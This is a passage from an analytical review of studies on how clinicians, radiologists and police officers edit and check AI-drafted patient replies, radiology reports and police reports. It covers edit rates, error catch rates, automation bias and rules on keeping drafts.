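Two studies of scientific writing are relevant to the first prediction. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared edits to AI-written and human-written drafts, with and without information about the source. When people with a master's degree or higher edited AI text, substitutions made up 41% of their edits if they knew the source and 23% if they didn't. Restructuring made up 38% if they knew and 22% if they didn't. Among college-educated editors who didn't know the source, the mix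 of edits was much the same for AI and human drafts. Knowing that a machine wrote the text therefore seems to change how people edit it, but these figures don't measure how many errors they caught.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. They may have deferred to the AI, or the abstracts may have needed less work. Authors who said they could recognise AI writing made larger edits than those who said they couldn't (257 characters compared with 158), but this difference wasn't robust once the researchers controlled for confidence and perceived readability.

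The best evidence that drafts influence doctors' decisions as well as their phrasing comes from the cancer specialists. Agreement between them on the content of replies rose from a kappa of 0.10 when they wrote from scratch to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Part of the increase has a simpler explanation, since busy doctors may agree with advice they would never have typed. That doesn't explain why the edited replies resembled the drafts, which were less likely to tell patients to come in. Automation bias or anchoring could explain the resemblance, but it isn't possible to tell which from this study.

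If reviewers miss errors because they trust the software too much, telling them how often it is wrong might help. Explaining its reasoning is less promising, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. If reviewers miss errors because they start from existing text, clinicians would do better to write down the diagnosis, doses and follow-up before opening the draft. A trial could test both ideas by giving reviewers the same flawed draft, telling some that a colleague wrote it and asking others to note their own plan first.

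## AI-drafted replies to patient messages

Clinicians can discard a drafted reply and write their own, and in most published trials they usually did. They can therefore remove an error by rejecting the whole draft or by editing it. An edit rate for only the drafts they used does not reflect the errors they removed by rejecting drafts.

### How the record system drafts a reply

Most hospitals that have tried these drafts use a tool from Epic, which sells electronic health records. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe how it worked at their Dutch hospital in 2024. One language model sorted incoming messages into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, to which the system added the patient's message and chart details such as age, allergies, current medicines and future appointments. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote a draft, and the clinician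 started either from that draft or from a blank page.

In a pilot at Ohio State University, the model drafting replies to general messages received the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and appointments, but not the doctor's notes. Two physicians read 201 of the pilot's drafts and found a problem with the information in 44% of them (Lee 2025, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*). Of the 139 drafts for general messages, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic worked, and 11 (8%) were "simply wrong". Some drafts may have had more than one of these problems. The physicians saw no more of the chart than the model did, so they would have missed any error that only the rest of the chart could reveal.

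Six physicians volunteered for the Ohio State pilot, and two left early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing its drafts took more mental effort than it saved. That version ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. But *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) suggests that access to the right information and instructions still matters. On 51 messages from cancer patients, clinicians rated Epic's drafts lower than drafts from two systems that the hospital managed itself, and thought Epic's would need more editing.

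### How many drafts clinicians use

Stanford ran one of the first large pilots in the summer of 2023. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the 162 clinicians in the pilot used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. This is the average of the clinicians' individual rates. Pooling all the replies gives about 14%, because clinicians who answered few messages tended to use drafts more often. The clinicians spent as long on their replies as before, although they reported less workload and exhaustion.

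The table compares this pilot with later figures. The second and third rows also come from the review by Hu and colleagues. The last row is calculated from a later Stanford sample in Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*.

| Setting | Drafts used | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 20% | Average of clinicians' own rates |
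| Primary care and three specialties | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Total use, before and after nurses joined |
| Primary care and specialty clinics | 12% | Use of 21,323 drafts |
| Dutch hospital, 2024 | 58% | Replies that a clinician started from the draft |
| Dutch hospital, 2024 | 25% | Replies that also passed a test of overlap with the draft |
| Stanford, 2024–25 | 8% | Drafts used in a sample of 1,570 |

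These figures don't show a trend, since the clinics, staff and definitions all differ. In the second row, use doubled after 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians, so the physicians may not have changed their habits. The two Dutch rows describe the same 919 replies. Clinicians started 529 of them from the draft, but only 227 passed the overlap test. Use also varied by department, from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, which sent only 27.

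The overlap test is doubtful. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe it as a match of at least 10% of the words, measured with BLEU-1. The replies that failed had a median of 1% on BLEU-1 but 58% on ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words. The two scores shouldn't be that far apart for texts of roughly similar length, so the 25% may leave out many replies that kept a good part of the draft.

The Dutch study's figure for "words adjusted" is the difference in word count between the draft and the reply, divided by the draft's word count. It therefore measures the change in length, not how much of the text clinicians edited. If a clinician replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 different words, the figure would be zero. The median was 18% for the replies that passed the overlap test.

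In live use, clinicians rarely send a draft unedited. Hu and colleagues report that, in the deployment in the second row, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, then at the initial usage rate of 17.5%, about 15% of the drafts they used had little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also reports low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits. The Indian eye doctors in the previous section left 76% of their drafts unedited, but they were answering common questions for a study and had no particular patient's history to add.

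Clinicians tend to spend the typing time that drafts save on reading. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept enough of the draft to pass the overlap test spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds before they began writing, compared with 34. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another trial in Hu and colleagues' review, access to drafts lengthened reading time and left reply time unchanged, while the replies became longer.

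### What the edits are for

Sharma and colleagues sorted the eye doctors' edits by purpose. Across 84 edited answers, they counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content (about 19% of the edits), and 9 changes of wording or structure. Many of the additions and corrections adapted generic answers to local practice. For example, one doctor shortened the fast before cataract surgery, which normally uses local anaesthetic, from the draft's six hours to two.

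Another draft included the false statement that nobody would put a needle in the patient's eye. One doctor changed it to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. A second doctor, who was instructing the model instead of editing directly, had it remove the sentence. Both edits corrected the error, but after the second, the reply no longer answered the question. The two edits would score the same in a count of corrected errors that didn't also include new omissions.

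### Predicting how much a clinician would edit

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) proposes EditJudge, a method to help developers estimate how much editing a draft needs without having a clinician review it. The method compares the draft with a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing it. A language model looks in the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences with matching content count as matches, and the rest count as additions the clinician would have to make. Any unmatched content in the draft counts as deletions.

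The *edit-F1* score combines the three counts:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two of the draft's sentences match the reply. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete six, so the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. A draft that fully matched the reply would score 1. The judging model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time, so the counts are probably accurate.

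The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what a good reply should include, scored 0.26. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. They interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

That reduction is measured against an odd baseline, which is deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply. In the invented example, this would mean deleting eight sentences and writing four, or 12 changes. Editing takes eight changes, a third fewer, which gives the score of 0.33. But a clinician who starts from a blank page writes only four sentences. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of the clinicians' content, and clinicians wanted only 20% of what the drafts contained. For every ten sentences a clinician wanted to send, the draft would supply about four, leaving six to write and about 17 to delete. Deleting is quicker than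 writing, but the clinician has to read all 21 sentences to know which four to keep.

For 40 of the messages, the researchers had three clinicians write replies, then scored each reply as if it were a draft for one of the other clinicians. The average score was 0.24, slightly below the best models' scores. A colleague's reply would therefore need about as much rewriting as the software's, even if both were medically correct, so heavy editing is weak evidence that a draft was wrong.

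Clinicians agreed more about what a reply should do, and their score rose to 0.62 when the researchers compared only broad themes, such as reassurance or arranging a test. The models' main weakness was that they rarely asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for the three smaller models when given no special training or instructions. For example, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft said that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. EditJudge would count that question as one added sentence, the same as an added "I hope you feel better soon".

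Dartmouth announced that its team analysed 146,000 conversations from a portal that uses AI to draft replies. According to the paper, about 144,000 of these were used for training. The scores come from three test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The results for Gemini and for the clinicians come from the set of 100, which used partly synthetic messages. The researchers could not use their models on live messages, so no clinician edited any of the drafts. EditJudge predicts how much a draft would have to change to match one clinician's reply, but it cannot show whether a clinician would make those changes or how long they would take.

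Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft will offer a substantial benefit only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it. The team plans to measure real editing time next.

### Drafts that would be unsafe without edits

The six cancer specialists in the previous section edited the drafts and also judged whether they were fit to send. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the US hospital group that ran the study, they considered 82.1% of GPT-4's drafts safe and 58.3% acceptable to send without further editing. At least 23.8% were therefore safe in their view but still needed changes, so editing those drafts may have improved the replies but didn't prevent harm.

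The specialists thought 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if left unedited, usually because the draft didn't urgently tell the patient to seek immediate care. Such a draft can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. GPT-4 had also generated the 100 patients and their questions, so these percentages may not apply to real messages.

When the specialists edited the drafts, they often kept the educational material, perhaps because they thought it was useful. Trust in software can't fully explain why the edited replies resembled the drafts. The specialists didn't know whether a person or GPT-4 had written each draft, and in 31% of cases they believed a person had.

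### Four flawed drafts among 18

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians correct dangerous drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a planted error.

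Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

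For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so the catch rate per error was between 25% and 35%. Only five physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft with no edits at all. Combining these ranges shows what the others did.

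| For each flawed draft | Physicians (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it but left the error | 4 to 8 |
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |

Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each flawed draft, and 38% to 64% of them corrected the error, depending on the draft. Knowing that a physician had edited one of these drafts would therefore be little help in predicting whether the error was gone.

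The physicians were much more confident than these results justify. In a later survey, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Of the 20 physicians, 15 called the drafts safe and 19 had sent an error, so at least 14 did both. They may have been rating the drafts as a whole, and 14 of the 18 had no planted error. Even so, a hospital that surveyed these physicians instead of checking their replies would have concluded that the tool was working well.

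Twenty physicians are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. If five of them catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The four errors are also a very small sample of what can go wrong in a draft, so their average catch rate isn't a reliable estimate for drafts in general.

Physicians might do better or worse at work than in this exercise. They might know the patient and could open the full chart, and they would be answering a real child's parent. But they would have more messages to get through and might see serious errors less often than in four drafts out of 18. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, a form of automation bias that gets worse as software improves. The exercise also asked physicians to edit every draft, but at work they could discard the bad ones.

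Nobody in the study wrote replies from scratch, so the study can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A physician writing without a draft might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug or rely on last year's vaccine guidance.

### Errors in used and discarded drafts

The later Stanford study provides evidence on which drafts clinicians discard. It used a language model to search for errors in the AI drafts for 1,570 real messages from October 2024 to January 2025, then compared the drafts clinicians had used with those they had not.

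| | Drafts | Errors | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

The drafts clinicians used had 60% fewer errors each. If clinicians had picked their 132 drafts at random, those drafts would have contained about 86 errors instead of 36. Clinicians seem fairly good at avoiding bad drafts, at least when the fault is obvious. The drafts they used were less likely to give incomplete answers, lack empathy, include another patient's data or have the wrong name in the greeting.

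The gap between 0.27 and 0.69 reflects which drafts clinicians chose to use and doesn't measure how many errors they caught. The table counts errors in the drafts as the software wrote them, before any editing. Clinicians may have corrected all 36 errors in the drafts they used, or none of them, so the 0.27 can't be read as a rate of retained errors.

Some subtle clinical errors were slightly more common among the used drafts. They included failing to refer an urgent problem onwards (up 1.1 percentage points), following the wrong guideline (0.9), leaving out advice on when to seek help (0.4) and not considering other diagnoses (0.3). The researchers had expected this, because a busy clinician can quickly spot a wrong name but has to think beyond the patient's question to notice a missing warning. The explanation is plausible and fits the ketoacidosis result, but with only 132 used drafts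 and 36 errors, each difference amounts to fewer than two errors. It is safer to conclude that selection clearly reduced the obvious faults, with no sign that it reduced these subtle ones.

The error counts depend on the automated checker, which often disagreed with a physician who independently labeled 100 of the drafts. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the checker in 36, and their lists of specific errors matched exactly for only half the drafts. The physician found 44% of the errors that the checker reported, and the checker found 58% of those that the physician reported. The checker flagged communication problems in more drafts than the physician did (32 versus 16) and clinical reasoning problems in fewer (36 versus 54). The true counts could therefore be quite different, particularly for the clinical errors that matter most.

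The method may also exaggerate the gap between used and discarded drafts. For each draft, the system gave the checker up to five similar messages with the replies clinicians had written, matched by physician, department and specialty. A draft that sounded like the clinician's usual replies could therefore score better and appeal more to that clinician, even if it was no more accurate.

The Stanford data include the clinician's final reply to every message. The 36 errors are in at most 36 drafts, so one physician could probably check in an afternoon how many of the errors reached a patient.

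## Radiology reports drafted from images

A radiologist who dictates a report has already read the image, so the speech recognition software can only get the words wrong. Software that drafts a report from the image also interprets it, so it can miss a finding, invent one, or misidentify an abnormality. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), one model described a lung compressed by a large pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) as a tumour, infection or fluid, an error that could not be corrected by proofreading.

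If a draft radiology report leaves out a broken rib, the rib is still visible in the image next to the text, whereas a clinician has to remember a symptom that a clinic note leaves out. A radiologist can therefore check for every kind of draft error without relying on memory, but may still miss some.

### Tools that write only the impression

Most radiology reports end with an *impression*, a short conclusion that the referring doctor may read first. Some tools draft only this part. Rad AI's *A Small Section on the Radiology Report With Outsized Impact* describes a product that turns the radiologist's dictated findings into an impression, which the radiologist then reviews. The draft is judged against the findings section, which is on the same page. Draft errors include dropping an important finding or stating a doubtful one as certain. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, the impression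 will omit it too, but that is the radiologist's error rather than a draft error.

*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a design for reporting systems that preferably draft impressions from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that are linked to evidence. The paper argues that this reduces the risk that readers will mistake the text for the software's own diagnosis.

Language models can make critical errors even when they draft from text. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists, most of them trainees, tried a language model on ten tasks. Six tasks, including translation, produced no critical errors, but two people who used the model to write conclusions reported several.

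*An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* measured how much readers edited impressions written by the model and by specialists. Readers changed an average of 12.3 words in the model's impressions and 5.7 in the specialists'. Since they changed almost half as many words in the specialists' text, a good part of the editing in AI drafts probably reflects readers' preferences.

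In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians rated impressions for 200 cancer CT reports without knowing who or what had written them. The radiologists who had written the original reports slightly preferred their own impressions to those of a custom model, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Independent radiologists had no preference. The clinicians rated unedited text, so the study doesn't measure how they would review AI drafts. Several of the researchers work for Rad AI.

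### Northwestern's drafts for X-rays

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafting of full reports in live practice at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the drafts to report 11,980 X-rays, 82% of which were chest X-rays. The draft was usually ready when they opened the image, and they had to attest that they had interpreted the image independently.

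The median edit rate, measured as the Levenshtein distance divided by the draft's length, was 31% for chest X-rays and 63% for others. Both figures cover only the drafts that radiologists chose to use. The main paper doesn't report what share of drafts went out unedited, but a quarter of chest drafts had an edit rate of 16% or less, so at most about a quarter of chest drafts can have gone out unchanged.

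Some of this editing was probably for style, since the software used one standard format and the radiologists had their own templates. Other edits were short but important, such as one in Huang and colleagues' supplement about whether fluid in the lungs "has improved" or "is unchanged". Reports took about 1.2 seconds longer for each extra word edited, but the time had no significant link to how much of the clinical content changed.

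On average, radiologists took 159.8 seconds per report with a draft, compared with 189.2 seconds for their earlier reports. In the supplement's figures for each radiologist, seven of the 22 were slower with drafts, and one accounted for about 79% of the net time saved. The average saving remained significant whichever radiologist the researchers left out, but another hospital might not save the same amount of time.

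Huang and colleagues checked for errors by counting addenda that corrected signed reports. They found 16 in 11,980 reports from before AI drafts were introduced and 17 in 11,980 reports written with them. The similar counts are reassuring only about errors that someone noticed after the report was signed.

The study's peer review is better evidence. Radiologists rated 400 reports written with drafts and 400 without, not knowing which were which. They read each image themselves before scoring its report, so the reference standard was their own interpretation. Clinical accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sets, but all the raters gave the same score for only 61% of reports. The raters didn't score the original drafts, so the catch rate is unknown. The signed reports might have been similarly accurate because radiologists corrected the drafts' errors, or because the drafts had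 few serious errors.

One part of the study measured errors in the drafts. The hospital searched the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays to find unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. The system had flagged 24 of the 33 identified in final reports. The drafts for the other nine reported no significant pneumothorax, though radiologists had called eight of these small, suspected or uncertain. The system also raised 22 alerts where the final report found no pneumothorax. Radiologists wrote most of those final reports without a draft, so in most cases the draft could not have influenced the report it was compared with.

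Northwestern later extended drafting to CT. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a conference abstract on 52,230 CT studies that reports an efficiency gain of nearly a quarter.

### Drafts approved without changes

Reader studies measure more directly how often radiologists accept drafts without edits. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes one led by Eun Kyoung Hong, in which five radiologists reviewed drafts for 756 public chest X-rays and two others assessed the drafts' quality. The share of drafts approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the study, and the average time per image fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

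The same software produced the drafts throughout, so the readers probably changed. They may have learned which drafts to trust or started checking less. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports the researchers' view that more unedited approvals did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. The researchers also want future studies to examine how growing confidence in AI affects diagnosis, which suggests they don't consider the matter settled.

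In other studies, radiologists say whether they would accept a report but do not sign it. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value* (2025), also by Hong's group, counts a draft as acceptable if the radiologist would endorse it as their own without changes. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a separate test in which seven chest radiologists judged drafts without a reference report, and ReachMD gives the results. The table adds figures from a September 2026 review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, and from a developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The technical report covers the previous version of the developer's model.

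| Source | AI drafts acceptable | Radiologists' reports acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 review (one large study) | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| ReachMD (no revision needed) | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Harrison.ai | 65.4% | 79.6% |

As with replies to patients, reports written by a colleague would often need editing too. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of radiologists' reports would not be acceptable to other radiologists.

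The studies disagree about what the software gets wrong. According to ReachMD, the drafts caught 81.2% of abnormalities that needed follow-up, compared with 59.4% for radiologists' reports, but they raised false alarms on 19.0% of images without such an abnormality, compared with 6.4% for radiologists. In the study the review describes, the two were much closer. False positives occurred in 11.3% of ratings for AI and 9.7% for radiologists, and false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8%. (The review's raw count of AI false positives doesn't match its percentage, so the 11.3% figure is doubtful.) A department needs to know which pattern its software follows, because reviewers have to reject false findings in the first case and search for missing ones in the second.

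### Two studies from 2026

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) tested a tool that drafts reports from individual findings. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then reported the same images again at least four weeks later. The second time, the tool listed each suspected finding with a heat map, the radiologist accepted or rejected the finding, and the accepted findings went into a template.

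Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. The median reporting time fell from two minutes unaided to 32 seconds with the tool. The tool may not account for the whole reduction, because all the radiologists did the unaided session first and the two sessions used different systems to record time.

The removals, which the paper calls evidence of "active clinical oversight", show that radiologists weren't accepting everything. But radiologists can check a suggested finding by looking at the place indicated, whereas they have to search the whole image for a finding the software missed. They finished fastest on X-rays classed as normal, with a median time of 12 seconds, although the main thing to check when the software listed nothing was whether it had missed something.

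The study didn't assess accuracy, and its reference standard was a single unaided reading. The researchers could still compare each radiologist's two reports on the same image and look especially for abnormalities that appear in the unaided report but not in the AI-assisted one.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists in China to edit AI drafts or write their own reports. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group produced a report, which a senior radiologist then revised and finalised.

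| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score (out of 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Pneumonia reported | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The last row is the most worrying. Both groups read images from the same patients, so differences in how sick the patients were can't explain why radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the software gave junior radiologists the confidence to change "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". That would be an improvement for patients who had the disease, but for the others it would remove a justified doubt, which the senior radiologist may have had to restore. Bai and colleagues don't report how much the senior radiologists changed.

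The reference standard can't settle the question either. Bai and colleagues used the published reports, which they acknowledge are an imperfect gold standard. In this trial, a published report could also contain text from the draft. If the software wrongly reports pneumonia, and the junior radiologist keeps the finding and the senior radiologist signs the report, the error becomes part of the standard used to judge the draft.

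### Why peer review can't establish the truth

Independent reviewers avoid that problem, but they disagree with each other. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists marked corrections in original reports and AI drafts. They found no errors in 97.7% of sentences in the original reports and 97.4% of those in the drafts. Only 74 of the 369 corrections to the drafts came from more than one reviewer, so the error count depends on how many reviewers must agree. Reviewers agreed even less often about corrections to the original reports.

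Requiring two radiologists to agree doesn't solve the problem, because both can miss the same faint nodule. Radiologists' reports missed about 40% of the abnormalities that needed follow-up, by the standard used in the test ReachMD describes. This makes them a flawed answer key, like the handwritten clinic notes described earlier.

For some findings, a later CT scan, a biopsy or the course of the patient's illness is a better reference standard. A hospital could take patients who had a CT soon after their chest X-ray, check both the draft and the signed report against the CT, and calculate a catch rate. These patients would be sicker than average. Some findings on CT are also invisible on an X-ray, so the reviewers would have to exclude anything a radiologist could not have seen on the X-ray.

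### Whether having the image helps

None of the studies above measured how many draft errors radiologists caught, so the evidence on whether having the image raises the catch rate is indirect, though some of it is encouraging. In Hong's other reader study from 2025, *Value of using a generative AI model in chest radiography reporting*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study* reports that drafts cut reading time by 42% and improved the detection of pleural lesions (abnormalities in the lining of the lungs) and of a widened mediastinum (the area between the lungs). The drafts drew attention to things that radiologists had missed with the image alone, but this is a benefit of correct drafts and is little evidence of how radiologists handle wrong ones. In the small CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues, planted errors made no significant difference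 to the final reports.

In a test with mammograms, however, being able to see the image didn't protect radiologists from the software's misses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the test, which used 60 mammograms, including 14 where the software missed something and 14 where it raised a false alarm. When the software missed something, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it, although both groups could see the image. The software gave suggestions instead of drafted text, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a full report.

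AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions about chest images but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

The reporting format can affect how much people look at the image. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked readers' eyes as they wrote free text, filled in a structured form, or edited a form that AI had already completed. Four novices and four more experienced readers each read 35 bedside chest X-rays, according to Radiology Business' *Combining structured reporting with AI drastically reduces turnaround times*. With structured forms, novices spent more of their attention on the image, but experienced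 readers hardly changed where they looked, as *Structured reporting improves radiography workflow* reports. However, the research on automation bias found that people can look at the evidence and still miss the error.

Korean specialists have been cautious about relying on radiologists to check AI drafts. For *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a 2025 position statement, 20 chest radiologists tried drafting software on 60 cases. According to the blogger jryoungw in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, they agreed that drafting was appropriate for health screening in hospitals with radiologists, provided a radiologist validated every report. They reached no such agreement for emergency rooms, intensive care or any of the other settings, even with a radiologist checking each draft.

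## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

An officer reviewing a drafted police report can check it against the footage from their own body camera. Draft One, the most popular drafting tool, generates reports from the audio alone. Until recently it kept no copy of its drafts, so nobody could compare a draft with the report the officer filed. The published studies instead measure how long reports take to write and how good they seem to readers.

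### How Draft One writes a report

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) adds detail to Axon's own description of the process. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 follows Axon's instructions to turn the audio transcript and the officer's entries into a narrative with a standard structure: the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion. The officer then fills in the bracketed prompts, edits the text and signs the acknowledgement.

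*Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, a study by the vendor, Axon, opens with a sample draft of about 250 words on a traffic stop. The draft has seven prompts for the officer to answer, including one about how the officer measured the driver's speed. The prompts make up 26% of the words, so an officer who deleted all seven and changed nothing else would have an edit rate of 26%. Anyone calculating edit rates for these reports should remove the prompts first, and count separately how many the officer answered and how many they just deleted.

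Some officers now describe aloud what they see so that it appears in the transcript. In KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, an officer in East Palo Alto, California, says she will mention a broken mirror or a bloody knife on the floor. This should reduce omissions, but it also makes the audio a less independent check on the report. KQED cites research by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on officers who shout "stop resisting" at people who are complying. If a draft said that such a person resisted, the audio would support it and only the video could show that it was false. The reference standard for a police report should therefore include the video.

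### Why outsiders couldn't check the drafts

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One's drafts disappeared and that an Axon product manager had told a roundtable this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word processor holds one author's work, while a Draft One report combines text from the company's software with the officer's changes. EFF is right at least about measurement, because drafts an officer wrote alone would reveal nothing about the software's mistakes.

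An outsider with only the final report and the footage could count the errors in the report, but could not tell whether the software or the officer introduced each one. They could not determine the edit rate, the number of retained errors or the catch rate.

EFF found that the logs recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. The AI-assisted reports were also often hard to find. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list theirs. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which put a disclosure in each one, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked which reports used the tool and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a records request.

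Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when EFF published. Axon scheduled a later product change, an optional setting for keeping drafts, for December 2025, two months after California made keeping them compulsory.

### What state laws require

California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025 as Chapter 587 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025). It has four main requirements for reports written wholly or partly with AI:

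- Each page must carry a disclosure, according to Police1. The California Legislature's *SB 524* gives the wording, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", and requires the report to name every AI program used.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
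- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who created the report and the footage behind it, as a California Senate press release explains.

The officer's verification is stricter than Axon's default acknowledgement, in which officers confirm that the report matches their recollection. An officer who misremembers an event can still sign Axon's statement honestly.

The last two requirements matter most for measurement because together they let a California department compare the draft, the signed report and the footage, provided it still has the footage. An outside researcher would still need to obtain the draft and the signed report from the department, because keeping a draft does not make it public.

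EFF also described a Utah bill that would require disclosure of AI-generated reports. Disclosure makes the reports easier to find, but it doesn't preserve the drafts. EFF's description dates from July 2025, so departments in Utah may want to check the text now in force.

### The Manchester trial

Adams and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, and collected 755 reports. The researchers used the records system's logs to measure the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it for review.

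They found no significant saving. The table shows their main estimate and three checks that left out the longest reports, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Change with Draft One | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
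| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

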